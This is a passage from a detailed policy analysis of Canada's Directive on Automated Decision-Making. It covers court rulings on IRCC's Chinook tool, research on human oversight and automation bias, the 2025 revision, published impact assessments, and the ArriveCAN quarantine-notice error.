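A refusal can be reasonable even if the department skipped its AIA, and following every requirement of the directive does not guarantee a reasonable one. An applicant might argue that the published directive created a legitimate expectation of certain procedures, which is one of the *Baker* factors, but would still have to persuade the judge that the process was unfair.

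### Haghshenas and the irrelevance of software

The leading ruling on Chinook is the Federal Court's *Haghshenas v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023). Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian, applied for a work permit to start a business installing and servicing elevators and escalators in British Columbia. An officer in Ankara refused the application five months later. In the notes, the officer criticized his business plan for projecting more than $540,000 in first-year profits without evidence of any clients, and for leaving out the cost of a suitable warehouse.

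Haghshenas argued that AI had helped produce the decision and that Chinook's reliability was in doubt. He said a decision made with Chinook could not be reasonable until IRCC explained how machine learning had replaced human input and affected results.

Justice Brown dismissed the case on 31 March 2023. He accepted that AI had assembled some of the input but found that an officer had made the decision. He said the question was whether the decision was reasonable, "whether or not artificial intelligence was used", and that a different approach "would elevate process over substance". He did not mention the directive.

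The case was a weak test of the lawyers' complaint because the officer had written specific criticisms of the business plan, so it would have been hard to argue that nobody had read it. The ruling also doesn't cover cases in which an officer makes the decision personally but relies on a summary that omits something important. If the officer's reasons are coherent, the applicant may have no way of knowing about the omission.

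The judge's account of Chinook also differs from IRCC's, because the department denies that the tool uses AI. In its 2024 document, IRCC complained that several Federal Court decisions had linked Chinook to AI. It then relied on *Haghshenas* for the principle that the tool's use is irrelevant.

According to Pushor Mitchell's *Are Decision-Makers Being Replaced with AI?* (2024), the court made similar findings in *Khorasgani* (2023) and *Kumar* (2024). In July 2026, Karas's *AI and accountability* still described *Haghshenas* as the leading authority.

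### When applicants win

Other applicants have won cases in which officers used Chinook, but because of the reasons the officers gave. The first three cases below come from Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, and the last two from Mondaq's *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made with AI*:

| Case | How Chinook came up | What the court found |
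|---|---|---|
| *Raja* (2023) | The applicant argued that it let officers extract information and produce notes too quickly for a fair assessment | No evidence that it had caused the officer to miss a key point or denied him a hearing |
| *Safarian* (2023) | The officer's notes on a study permit were mostly standard text that appeared to come from Chinook | Standard text is allowed, but these reasons were illogical, so the court set the refusal aside |
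| *Khosravi* (2023) | An officer who used Chinook did not respond meaningfully to a detailed study plan | The officer had not considered the plan adequately, but Chinook had not necessarily caused this |
| *Espinosa Cotacachi* (2024) | The applicant argued that quick, similar refusals for her whole family showed that the officer had relied on Chinook | This was speculation, and the family's reasons were similar because their documents were the same |
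| *Pjetracaj* (2025) | The applicant argued that the officer had delegated a visitor visa decision to Chinook | No evidence that the officer had used it, and an objection to Chinook needs "clear evidence" anyway |

The two successful challenges in the table, *Safarian* and *Khosravi*, did not depend on proof of how the software worked. Justice Grammond decided both, and in *Khosravi* he recognized that a tool could show an officer only part of an application, which might make the resulting decision unreasonable. His reasoning is close to what the lawyers had been saying since 2021, but an applicant still has to find the omission in the officer's reasons.

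Asking for "clear evidence" is reasonable when a claim rests only on the speed of a decision, but the standard is hard to meet when the department has the applicant's evidence or the evidence no longer exists. Mondaq suggests that some applicants may need to hire technical experts and question the decision-maker, as the applicants in *Mehrara* did.

### Mehrara and the missing spreadsheets

Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian with a background in chemical engineering, had run a production business that stopped operating during the COVID-19 pandemic. Royal Roads University in British Columbia accepted her into a master's program in management, and she planned to use the degree to run a successful workshop. She wanted to bring her son while her husband stayed in Iran. An officer refused her study permit, reasoning that travelling with her child would weaken her ties to Iran and that her studies did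 not seem a logical next step. According to the file notes, the officer had used "Chinook 3+".

Her lawyers argued that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion, meaning it had restricted the officer's freedom to decide independently. They asked the court to stop presuming that officers who used Chinook had considered all the evidence. They also argued that the court could not review the decision properly without the deleted spreadsheet and working notes. Will Tao supplied a 1,105-page affidavit, mostly documents about IRCC's technology.

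Justice Battista set the refusal aside on 3 October 2024 because the officer had not explained why travelling with one family member and leaving another behind would reduce Mehrara's incentive to return, and had doubted the logic of her studies without addressing her detailed plan. The judge ordered a different officer to decide the applications again, but did not tell IRCC to process them without Chinook.

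The judge rejected the arguments about the software. He found the fettering claim speculative, partly because it relied on the applicants' disputed estimate of how long the officer had spent on the file. He left the presumption about evidence in place because an applicant can rebut it by showing that the reasons omit something important. He found the missing material irrelevant to this case because he could compare the evidence with the reasons without it.

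He also found that the spreadsheet did not generate information. Everything in it except the working notes was also in GCMS. He treated the notes as passing thoughts that the final reasons had replaced. This makes sense when deciding whether the reasons justify the result, but a passing note could be the best evidence available of whether the officer read the study plan before choosing the reasons.

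The risk indicators raised the more serious issue of possible bias. Since 2023, IRCC has used machine learning in its Integrity Trends Analysis Tool to look for patterns in applications linked to past misconduct, such as forged documents. Officers in a separate risk unit decide whether to investigate, and the officers who decide applications get the results of any investigation. Justice Battista accepted that problematic categories from this tool could introduce bias if they reached Chinook, although the evidence showed a firewall and a process to prevent this. Mehrara's file had no risk indicator, and the officer testified that she did not know what the indicators in Chinook were.

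He warned that in future cases daily deletion "may not reflect best practice", particularly for applications with risk indicators. He wrote that requiring officials to justify their exercise of public power would be hollow without a basic understanding of how they exercise it. The issue had already come up in *Ocran*. According to CILA's *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the Use of Assisted Decision Making*, the court dismissed that case on other grounds in 2022 and did not decide whether a record without the spreadsheets was deficient.

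Justice Battista told applicants who want such records to file a motion for documents. Mehrara's lawyers had not filed one because there was nothing left to produce. An applicant needs evidence that Chinook affected the decision, but IRCC may have deleted that evidence before the applicant received the refusal.

The judge did not mention the directive either, and neither do Karas and Asadi in their review of the Chinook rulings. Those rulings concern a tool that prepares files for officers, so they do not settle whether a triage system that approves some applicants' eligibility is fair to those it does not approve.

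Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that judicial review is a poor way to find out how government uses technology, and recommends access-to-information requests and statutory reform. Tao goes further in his thesis, arguing that courts weaken both kinds of review when they don't understand the process behind a decision. He wants procedural protections in the immigration statute so that officials are more likely to get decisions right the first time.

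The courts still protect some people. An officer has to give reasons, so a judge can see when those reasons ignore the evidence, and Mehrara won without proving anything about Chinook. But this protection comes only after a refusal and only for people who sue. It also works better against poor reasoning than against a well-written refusal based on an incomplete summary.

### Green's critique of human oversight

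Ben Green, an American researcher who studies government algorithms, has a broader objection to rules like Canada's. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and argued that few policymakers had tested their assumption that people will notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which people often do badly.

Green argues that requiring a human check that doesn't work can be worse than useless. The requirement makes a flawed system seem safe enough to adopt, and when the system harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake. He proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. He would then give the public a democratic say before an agency adopts the algorithm.

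Canada's human decision rule is open to this criticism, because neither the 2021 nor the 2023 text required departments to test whether officers could detect a system's errors. The criticism applies less to the directive as a whole, which doesn't rely on officers alone. Its other safeguards include bias tests, peer review and a published AIA, which resemble the first half of Green's proposal, although a department can publish its AIA without approval from anyone outside government.

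### What happens when the computer is wrong

Experiments support Green's doubts about human overseers. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how European Union institutions handle personal data, describes one in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In that study, published in *Radiology* in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested classifications that the radiologists believed came from AI. The least experienced readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

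Experience helped, but even the experts got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. These were trained specialists looking at the original images, so the software had not hidden the evidence from them. An officer could complete the directive's required training without practising on cases where the system is wrong.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested discrimination more directly in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). About 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Participants given a discriminatory system were about as likely to follow its recommendations as those given a fair one. If officers behaved the same way, a human final decision would do little to stop a biased model from producing biased results.

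Neither experiment tested Canadian officers, who have legal duties and may have to defend their decisions in court. The results are most relevant to software that recommends an answer. They are less relevant to IRCC's visitor visa system, which hides its triage results from officers, and to Chinook if it only rearranges a file. With those tools, the greater risk may be that officers never see some of the information, or that they select a standard reason because it is quicker than writing their own.

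In the earlier example of benefit claims, the effect of human review depends heavily on the officers' error rate. If the software gives a wrong recommendation in 50 of 1,000 claims, officers might catch 10 of these errors but also wrongly reject 2% of the 950 correct recommendations, which adds 19 new errors. The department would then make 59 mistakes instead of 50, after 200 hours of review. If officers caught 80% of the software's errors, with the same rate of wrong rejections, the department would make 29 mistakes, but the human decision rule doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

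### When a human has the title but not the power

According to the EDPS report, officials may not correct a system even when they formally can, for example because they think they lack the expertise to question it or fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later turns out to be right. In Durham, England, police officers kept the final say over a tool introduced in 2017 to predict reoffending, but according to the report they frequently followed its recommendation.

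When staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants organizations to presume that the process is automated and apply effective oversight accordingly. This is stricter in one respect than Canada's directive, which accepts an officer's final decision at Level III regardless of how often the officer simply agrees with the system. The 2025 revision added a duty to record overrides, which could partly show how often officers agree.

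Karina Juma, an immigration lawyer, makes a similar point about IRCC in Mach's article. She argues that a tool has in effect made a recommendation if it sorts or presents information in a way that leads an officer to a different result. This goes a little too far, because any filing system affects what an officer notices first. But IRCC could measure whether Chinook changes results by giving officers the same applications with and without it and comparing their decisions.

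### Why human decisions can still be worth having

These findings don't show that software should make the decisions alone. The experiments measured how people respond to a recommendation, but part of the case for human decisions is that they can deal with situations the software's designers did not foresee. Suppose Nora's relative has severe seizures a few times a month and needs someone nearby at all hours, but the form asks only for hours of active care per week. The software could process every field correctly and still rate the need as small. An officer who reads the doctor's letter could understand why the need is greater than the form suggests.

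A department could have the software refer such claims to an officer and process the rest automatically. The EDPS recommends referral for unclear welfare cases, such as those with conflicting income records or hardship that the applicant cannot document. But it warns that systems often fail to detect when a case is beyond their competence. An unclear claim that the software classifies as routine may never reach an officer. This is a good argument for requiring a human decision in every high-impact case, including those classified as routine.

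Another reason is that some laws give officials discretion to weigh circumstances that a fixed rule cannot settle in advance, as in Mavis Baker's humanitarian application. Software can show an officer relevant facts, but Parliament gave the officer the power to decide how much they matter. An officer who merely adopts the software's answer has not really used that power.

A human decision-maker can also answer for the result. The officer in *Mehrara* had to give an affidavit and face questions from the applicants' lawyers, and a judge could tell IRCC to have someone else decide. This accountability has value even if the officer is no more accurate than the software. It can also be unfair to the officer, who may have to defend a refusal based on a summary she did not write and had little time to check.

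## The 2025 revision of the human involvement rule

The directive changed again in June 2025, after a fourth review that TBS began in summer 2024. In its November 2024 consultation draft, TBS proposed the first substantial rewording of the human decision rule. A human would still make the final decision at Levels III and IV, but humans would also have to review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness. At Levels I and II, humans would be able to override the output.

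The draft changed before the Treasury Board adopted it. The section numbers in TBS's later guidance don't match the draft's, so the draft shows what TBS wanted in 2024 but not necessarily what departments must do now.

### What the fourth review covered

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS) explained its plans in a slide deck, *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The deck's seven topics were compliance monitoring, excluded organizations, the definition of AI, human rights, persons with disabilities, banned uses, and the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA). Human oversight was not a topic, and the new wording on human involvement appeared on a slide of additional edits near the end. That slide covered only Levels I and II, and the changes for Levels III and IV were in a separate document with the full text.

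TBS said the change was meant to clarify that people still take part in quality assurance and overrides when the system makes the decision. The deck did not mention automation bias, although TBS's team had raised it during the third review.

### Old and proposed wording

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat published the draft side by side with the 2023 text. These are the differences on human involvement:

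| | 2023 text | November 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Heading in Appendix C | "Human-in-the-loop for decisions" | "Ensuring human involvement" |
| General duty | The system allows for human "intervention" when appropriate | The system allows for human "involvement" when appropriate |
| Levels I–II: who decides | "Decisions may be rendered without direct human involvement" | Same, but the wording also covers assessments |
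| Levels I–II: role of staff | Not stated | Humans take part in quality assurance and can override the system's decisions |
| Levels III–IV: who decides | A human makes the final decision | Same |
| Levels III–IV: during the process | "Specific human intervention points" | "Clearly defined human involvement" |
| Levels III–IV: review | Not stated | Humans review decisions or recommendations for "accuracy and appropriateness" |
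| Levels III–IV: override | Not stated | Humans can override decisions and assessments |

The duty to review is the most important of these proposals. Under the 2023 text, an officer at Level III could make the final decision after seeing little more than a score. Under the draft, someone would have to check whether the recommendation was accurate, which is hard to do without the documents it was based on. In Nora's case, that would mean comparing the software's reading with her doctor's letter. The reviewer would also have to check whether the recommendation was appropriate, and could conclude that hours of active care are the wrong measure for a relative with unpredictable seizures.

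The draft still set no minimum time per case and did not list what the officer must be able to see. It also did not specify whether humans had to review every output or only a sample, although the former is the more natural reading where a human makes each final decision. A department that allowed two minutes per claim would have been easier to criticize under the draft, but only if outsiders learned of the limit.

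Replacing "intervention points" with "involvement" could have weakened the rule. Someone at an intervention point can change what happens next, but "involvement" also covers an employee who only scans documents into the system. The override clause prevents most of this weakening by giving officers the power to override, but it does not protect those whose managers discourage them from using it.

The draft also has humans review "decisions" made by the system at levels where a human must make the final decision. These can only be intermediate decisions, such as a finding that a claimant meets one of several conditions, but a careless reader might think an officer can satisfy the rule by reviewing the system's final decision.

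At Level II, the power to override would help Nora only after something, such as a complaint or a random check, had brought her claim to an officer's attention. The slide deck also said that staff would be notified when the system produced "undesirable outputs", but the full draft does not include this. It would have been difficult to apply, because software that misreads a letter usually gives no sign of it.

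The draft included one idea that TBS had not adopted in 2023. From Level II upward, when a department refused someone a benefit or service, its explanation would have to include how officers had used the system's output. At Level III, Nora might then learn whether an officer had read the letter or relied on the software's summary, as long as the department described her case and not just its usual procedure. However, the draft's rules on notice and explanation no longer mentioned training data, which the 2023 text had required departments to describe.

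### What an override log can reveal

Under the draft, departments would have to document client complaints, unexpected impacts, and human overrides of the system's decisions or assessments, and use these records to identify and correct problems. In the slide deck, TBS listed this duty under protections for persons with disabilities and described it as a way to document "system failures". TBS was treating overrides as signs of problems with the software, and the records would be less useful for finding problems with the human review.

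Suppose the benefit program is at Level III and three officers have each decided 1,000 claims, assigned at random. The log might look like this:

| Officer | Claims decided | Overrides | Refusals changed to approvals | Approvals changed to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luc | 1,000 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Priya | 1,000 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Dana | 1,000 | 52 | 10 | 42 |

Luc almost never disagrees with the software, even though he received the same mix of claims as his colleagues, so his manager should ask whether he is reading the files. Priya and Dana override the software about equally often but in opposite directions, so they may be applying different standards. If many of Priya's overrides involve letters from one hospital, the software may be misreading that hospital's form, a problem the department can fix.

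The log does not show who was right. Suppose the software's recommendation was wrong in 50 of each officer's claims, and the department has an independent expert recheck them all:

| Officer | Software errors corrected | Software errors missed | Correct recommendations wrongly changed | Final mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luc | 4 | 46 | 0 | 46 |
| Priya | 40 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Dana | 12 | 38 | 40 | 78 |

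The software alone would have made 50 mistakes per 1,000 claims. Priya reduces this to 20 and Dana increases it to 78, although their override rates are nearly the same. Luc, whose record looks the most worrying, does slightly better than the software.

The department could find this out without rechecking every claim. It could have other officers decide a random sample without seeing the software's recommendation, or add test claims that it knows the software gets wrong, but the draft did not require either method.

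The draft also did not require officers to give reasons for an override, although TBS had proposed such a requirement in its 2018 white paper. Without reasons, the department has to reopen the file to learn whether the software misread a document or the officer had information the software lacked. The number of claims in which officers agreed with the software should be easier to find, because the draft separately required departments to document the system's decisions and assessments.

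Logging overrides can also change how officers behave. If they believe managers treat overrides as mistakes or delays, they will probably override the software less often. The log would then make the software look more accurate, even if it had not improved.

For some systems, an override log would record little. For example, officers cannot override the triage tiers in IRCC's visitor visa system because IRCC hides the tiers from them. The log would therefore not show that an applicant waited longer because the software had wrongly kept him out of the routine tier. Complaints might not reveal the problem either, since applicants don't know their tier.

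### Training, approval and a report to TBS

The 2023 text required no training at Level I and only documentation at Level II. Under the draft, every employee who develops, uses, manages or makes decisions relating to a system would get training suited to their role. At Levels III and IV, the training would cover technical aspects of the system and would be recurring. The 2023 text required recurring training only at Level IV. But the draft dropped the Level IV requirement to verify that employees had completed their training.

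The draft also dropped the word "review" from the purpose of the training. Training under the 2023 text was meant to enable employees to "review, explain and oversee" a system, while the draft would teach them to "use, oversee, explain or maintain" it. The omission may have been an editing accident, but it fits badly with a new duty to review outputs.

The assistant deputy minister responsible for the program would approve the operation of systems at Levels I and II, which had needed no special approval. The deputy head and the Treasury Board would keep their roles at Levels III and IV. The assistant deputy minister would also approve the AIA before publication, making a senior official accountable for its answers. Because that official runs the program that hopes to save money or time through automation, this approval would guard more against careless answers than optimistic ones.

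TBS also wanted to require departments to send it an approved summary before launching a system, explaining how the system's use was fair, effective and transparent and met the directive's requirements. TBS would publish an annual summary of these reports, and the Chief Information Officer would monitor implementation and recommend improvements.

Before launch, a department can describe its intervention points and training but has no overrides or complaints to report, which limits what TBS could learn about human oversight from these summaries. The draft did not require a second summary after officers had used the system for a year.

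### Which proposals are in force

The revised directive appears to date from 24 June 2025, the day the government updated its scope guide. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring systems developed or procured before 24 June 2025 into compliance, according to *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector* in The Button Newsletter, which is published by a digital services company. The Treasury Board added this transition period, which was not in the draft.

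Both the 2023 text and the draft required a human final decision at Levels III and IV, so that requirement very probably remains. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat confirmed on its AIA page in May 2026 that the extent of human involvement still increases with the impact level. That page and TBS's other guidance settle some of the remaining points:

| Proposal in the draft | Status |
|---|---|
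| Departments approve AIAs as well as reviewing and updating them | In force |
| Departments publish AIAs on the Open Government Portal | In force |
| Publication in a journal can no longer replace peer review | Probably in force, since the peer review guide no longer offers this option |
| Agents of Parliament must comply | Possibly in force, since the scope guide does not name them among its excluded institutions |
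| Departments record complaints, unexpected impacts and overrides | Probably in force, judging by the section numbers |
| Departments send TBS a compliance summary | The directive has a new reporting duty in the same place, but its content may differ |
| Humans review outputs for accuracy and appropriateness at Levels III–IV | Proposed, not confirmed |
| Humans can override decisions at every level | Proposed, not confirmed |
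| Employees get role-based training at every level | Proposed, not confirmed |
| Assistant deputy ministers approve systems at Levels I–II | Proposed, not confirmed |

The section numbers are indirect evidence that the revised directive kept the draft's duty to record overrides. Peer review was subsection 6.3.5 in 2023, and the draft moved it to 6.3.6 by inserting the recording duty before it. In the revised directive, peer review is 6.3.7, so two more subsections come before it than in 2023, and one of them is probably the recording duty.

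The numbering also suggests that the Treasury Board kept the requirement for backup plans, which TBS had proposed deleting because other policies already covered the subject. The deletion would have left two subsections between Gender-based Analysis Plus and legal consultation, but the revised directive has three, as the 2023 text did. The Treasury Board could instead have deleted the requirement and added something else there.

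The new reporting duty may be broader than the one in the draft. On the AIA page, TBS suggests that departments use their reporting and monitoring to decide when to review an AIA, which would make more sense if they also reported after launch.

### What respondents asked for

AIGS Canada, a non-profit that works on AI safety policy, wanted the government to go much further. In AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), it called for safeguards comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation. It made four main requests:

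- **Continuous monitoring.** The directive already required departments to monitor outcomes on a schedule. The draft added unfair outcomes and human rights obligations to what they must check, but kept the schedule. IAB Canada's *Policy Summer Reading List*, a note from an advertising trade body, lists monitoring for human rights implications among the elements of the updated directive, so this part of the draft seems to have survived.
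- **Stronger human oversight.** The draft's review and override clauses would partly meet this request, but TBS had already proposed them before AIGS Canada's submission.
- **Mandatory safety cases.** A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The proposed compliance summary is the nearest equivalent, but it asks a department to explain how it follows the rules and does not require an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.
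- **Scenario planning.** The draft did not require departments to work through possible failures in advance. Backup plans cover only one of them, a system that stops working.

The comparison with aviation suits some federal systems better than others. Few benefit programs can cause a sudden disaster, but an error in one can affect thousands of people before anyone notices, so it would be reasonable to require a department to show in advance how it would detect such errors. Requiring a full safety case for a Level I system would be excessive. At Level IV, where the Treasury Board already has to approve the system, a safety case would give ministers something more useful to examine than a questionnaire score.

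The Canadian Bar Association has called for legislation on automated systems, while conceding that it would not solve every problem. TBS could not have met that request by revising a directive. It also had another chance to act on the third review's suggestion that people be able to ask for a service without automation, but the draft did not give them that right.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat asked for views on banning some uses of AI, including manipulative deepfakes, social scoring, and real-time facial recognition in public places, with limited exceptions. Its *4th Review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making Consultation Survey Questions* explained that the bans would go into two broader instruments, the Policy on Service and Digital and the Directive on Service and Digital, so they could apply to systems that make no administrative decisions.

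Two of the examples depended partly on whether a human was involved: inferring emotions to make a decision "without human oversight", and police action based only on a predicted probability of crime. A department might have avoided either ban by adding an officer to the process, even one who usually followed the software. The Treasury Board amended the two instruments in August 2025, but the changes apparently did not include the bans. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025) described the amendments as clarifying the role of organizations that provide internal services across government.

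### The peer review guide

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS) gave more detailed instructions on outside review than on human oversight. It published its *Guide to peer review of automated decision systems* on 6 January 2025, two days before the consultation closed. The guide drew on a 2020 report by Kelly Bronson and Jason Millar of the University of Ottawa, and the university says TBS adopted many of the report's recommendations.

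The online version, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, uses the revised directive's section number. It recommends one to three months for a review, and reviewers should normally have at least five years of relevant experience. If reviewers find discrepancies in the AIA that call for a new one, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. This matters for the human decision rule because a system that the department has wrongly placed at Level II would otherwise be reviewed under the wrong requirements.

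The 2023 text allowed a department to publish a summary of the review without involving the reviewer. In the guide, TBS now expects the department to consult the reviewer on the summary and to justify not publishing the full report. TBS also encourages departments to publish a response to the findings. At Level IV, the experts must produce at least two independent reports, so they cannot settle their disagreements in a single text.

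The department still chooses the reviewer and may pay for the work. In its guide, TBS lists payment as a possible conflict of interest, but because the directive allows contractors to do reviews, TBS asks only that payment be fair and documented. It also warns departments against trading reviews of each other's systems and recommends using experts from outside the department. These precautions are sensible, but the Treasury Board classifies guides as voluntary.

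Human oversight is a small part of the review. Departments should give reviewers a description of the points of human intervention and the training and instructions for employees. A good reviewer could use these to ask whether officers have enough time and information. But the suggested documents do not include a test of whether officers catch the system's errors, so a reviewer would usually have to judge the oversight from its description.

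### The 2023 text in later writing

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat did little to announce the revision. Its list of *Policy on Service and Digital Announcements*, updated in March 2026, has an entry for the 2023 amendments to the directive but none for those of 2025. This may help explain why some later work overlooks the 2025 amendments.

*Law at the Speed of AI*, a November 2026 paper on legal controls for AI agents, still cites the directive "as amended 25 April 2023" and quotes the old rule on intervention points. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, also gives 25 April 2023 as the date of enactment in its entry *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)*.

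*SCITUS* (2026), a paper that adapts an American risk framework for Canada, gives the June 2026 deadline correctly but is unreliable on the safeguards. For example, it says peer review starts at Level III, although the directive requires it from Level II.

These mistakes matter less for the requirement that a human make the final decision, which the draft did not change, than for the related duties. A department that relied on the 2023 wording could keep an officer in charge of every Level III decision and still miss a new duty to record how often that officer disagreed with the software. If TBS keeps to its two-year cycle, its next review is due in 2027, when it could use any override records that departments have kept since the 2025 revision.

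## How departments have complied: assessments, the AI Register and audits

Override records will help TBS in its next review only if departments keep them. Departments' compliance with the directive's older requirements gives some idea of whether they will. The easiest of these requirements to check is that departments publish their AIAs.

### The published assessments

Departments had published five AIAs when the third review began in 2022. By April 2024 they had published 18, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. They released at least five more by November 2025, for a total of at least 23 if they haven't withdrawn any.

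The Open Government Portal, the federal site for public data, lists assessments with a release date and a short description, but these summaries do not include the score or impact level. IRCC gave the levels of its first seven assessments in a 2023 reply to a member of Parliament. The table combines these sources with the full assessments for employment insurance and work permits. A dash marks a detail missing from all of them.

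| System | Department | Released | Raw score | Level | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spouses and partners in Canada | IRCC | Aug. 2021 | – | II | Officer for refusals |
| ArriveCAN vaccination checks | Public Health Agency | Oct. 2021 | – | – | Border officer, except for air travellers the app cleared |
| Visitor visas | IRCC | Jan. 2022 | – | II | Officer |
| Visitor records (longer stays) | IRCC | Oct. 2022 | – | II | Officer for refusals |
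| Mental Health Benefit | Veterans Affairs | Dec. 2022 | – | – | – |
| Privately sponsored refugees | IRCC | Dec. 2022 | – | II | Officer for refusals |
| Integrity Trends Analysis Tool | IRCC | Dec. 2022 | – | II | Officer |
| Ukrainian emergency travel | IRCC | Jan. 2023 | – | II | Software for some approvals |
| Work permits inside Canada | IRCC | Sept. 2023 | 52 | II | Officer |
| International Experience Canada work permits | IRCC | Nov. 2023 | – | – | Officer for refusals |
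| Disability benefits | Veterans Affairs | Jan. 2024 | – | – | – |
| Knockri hiring pilot | TBS | Feb. 2024 | – | – | – |
| Assistant for the pay backlog | Public Services and Procurement | Apr. 2024 | – | – | – |
| Passport processing | IRCC | Apr. 2024 | – | – | – |
| ReportIn app | Canada Border Services Agency | Nov. 2024 | – | – | Staff review every report |
| Air cargo targeting | Transport Canada | By Nov. 2024 | – | – | – |
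| Passport facial recognition | IRCC | Aug. 2025 | – | – | – |
| Study permit extensions | IRCC | Nov. 2025 | – | – | Officer for refusals |
| Employment insurance recalculations, earlier assessment | Employment and Social Development | – | 27 | II | No officer for files the model expects to stay the same |
| Employment insurance recalculations, later assessment | Employment and Social Development | – | 30 | I | Same |

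The table is incomplete. For example, it omits the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, which *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) lists among the bodies that have used the AIA. But it shows that departments have published unevenly. IRCC accounts for 11 of the 20 assessments listed, and no other department has more than two.

It also shows how varied the systems are. According to the Government of Canada, Transport Canada's software assesses the risk of cargo before it goes onto a plane bound for Canada. The Open Government Portal lists the pay assistant, which is meant to clear a backlog of federal employees' pay cases, and, under staffing, the Knockri pilot. The pilot is an early result of the 2023 revision, which brought hiring software under the directive. TBS, which oversees compliance with the directive, released the pilot's assessment itself.

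### How often the human decision rule has applied

Nine of the 20 assessments have a known level. Eight are at Level II and one is at Level I, so the rule requiring a human decision at Levels III and IV applied to none of them. Seven of the nine are IRCC's and two are for employment insurance, so they are a poor sample of the whole government. One of the other 11 could be at Level III, but no confirmed case shows how a department designed its intervention points under the rule or how its officers worked with them.

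IRCC rated its refugee sponsorship tools Level II, which the directive describes as a moderate impact that is probably reversible. Private sponsorship lets groups of Canadians bring refugees to Canada, and a refusal can leave a family in danger, which hardly fits that description. IRCC may have reasoned as it did for its work permit tools, which it rated low-impact because they could not refuse anyone.

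IRCC (2023) states that officers make the final decision on every work permit application covered by its tools. As with visitor visas, this is the department's own choice, and it could end the practice if it updated the AIA and the new answers kept the system below Level III.

A higher impact level would be less surprising for ReportIn. People who have to report to the border agency can use the app instead of going to an office. It checks their identity with facial recognition and their location with geographic data. According to the Government of Canada, trained staff review every report. At Level III, this review could count as an intervention point, but a human would still have to make any final decision that someone had broken their reporting conditions.

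### The employment insurance model

The employment insurance model is an example of a system to which the human decision rule does not apply. When new information arrives about a claim, officers may have to recalculate the benefit. Employment and Social Development Canada says this has produced about 300,000 recalculations a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic.

The department applies the model, a random forest, only to claims that have ended or gone dormant. The model predicts whether recalculating each claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the files where it predicts no change and send officers the ones where a change is most likely. Staff check a random sample of the closed files, and an officer will recalculate any claim if the claimant asks about it.

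In the later assessment, the department called this partial automation, in which the system supports an officer. That describes the files that officers receive, but an officer may not be involved when the department closes a file based on the model's prediction. The department had recognized this in its earlier assessment, answering that the system would replace a decision that a human would otherwise make.

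The later assessment put the model at Level I with 30 points, two short of Level II. In the first assessment, the department had answered yes to the question about public scrutiny. The same answer in the later one would have added three points and put the model at Level II. Under the 2023 rules, Level II would have required peer review, a notice in all service channels and a Gender-based Analysis Plus. The department answered that it had not done this analysis for the data.

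The missing notice weakens the safeguard for claimants who ask about their file. Someone who was underpaid on an old claim has little reason to contact the department if they don't know there was anything to recalculate. At Level I, the department must publish a general explanation of the system, but a former claimant would have to look for it.

Both assessments give the model's accuracy on "no change" claims as 90%, but it is unclear how many people might be affected because that figure could mean two things. It could mean that 90% of the files the model marks as unchanged really are unchanged. In that case, if the department closed 10,000 files, it would close 1,000 of them by mistake. Or it could mean that the model recognizes 90% of the files that really are unchanged, which would not show how many of the others it closes by mistake.

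The earlier assessment by Employment and Social Development Canada also puts the probability of a change at around 10%. If that rate holds for all the old files, the department could close them all without a model and be right about 90% of the time. The model would be useful only if its error rate on the files it closed were below about 10%. Neither assessment gives the figures needed to check this, and a reviewer would probably have asked for them.

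The likely harm to each person is fairly small. The department estimated that claimants who were owed a higher benefit but did not receive it would lose a median of $300 and an average of $900, so a few would lose much more than most. Some errors would benefit claimants, because the department would miss overpayments. If officers recalculated every old claim, they would have less time for people waiting for benefits now. Closing files automatically is therefore reasonable, as long as the department checks enough of them and publishes the error rate.

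### ArriveCAN sent the wrong message after officers made the right decision

Travellers used the ArriveCAN app during the pandemic to give the government their travel and health information. The assessment released in October 2021 covered software that scanned their proof of vaccination, according to the Government of Canada. The app's best-known error came from another function, which recorded whether a traveller was exempt from quarantine.

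The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023) traces the error to version 3.0 of the app, which the border agency released on 28 June 2022. If Apple users saved a form after selecting the travellers and finished it later, the app failed to calculate their exemption and left the field at its default value of "false". About 10,200 fully vaccinated, exempt people received instructions to quarantine. The messages warned of fines of up to $5,000, and public health staff who saw the same wrong value could call people who didn't respond.

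Border officers' software worked out each traveller's status separately and correctly showed these people as exempt, so officers did not tell them to quarantine. The app sent its messages anyway. The officers' correct check did not control what the government did next.

The Commissioner's office concluded that the agency had not taken all reasonable steps to keep the information accurate, as the *Privacy Act* requires. It expected three things of a system that relies on humans for final decisions with serious adverse effects:

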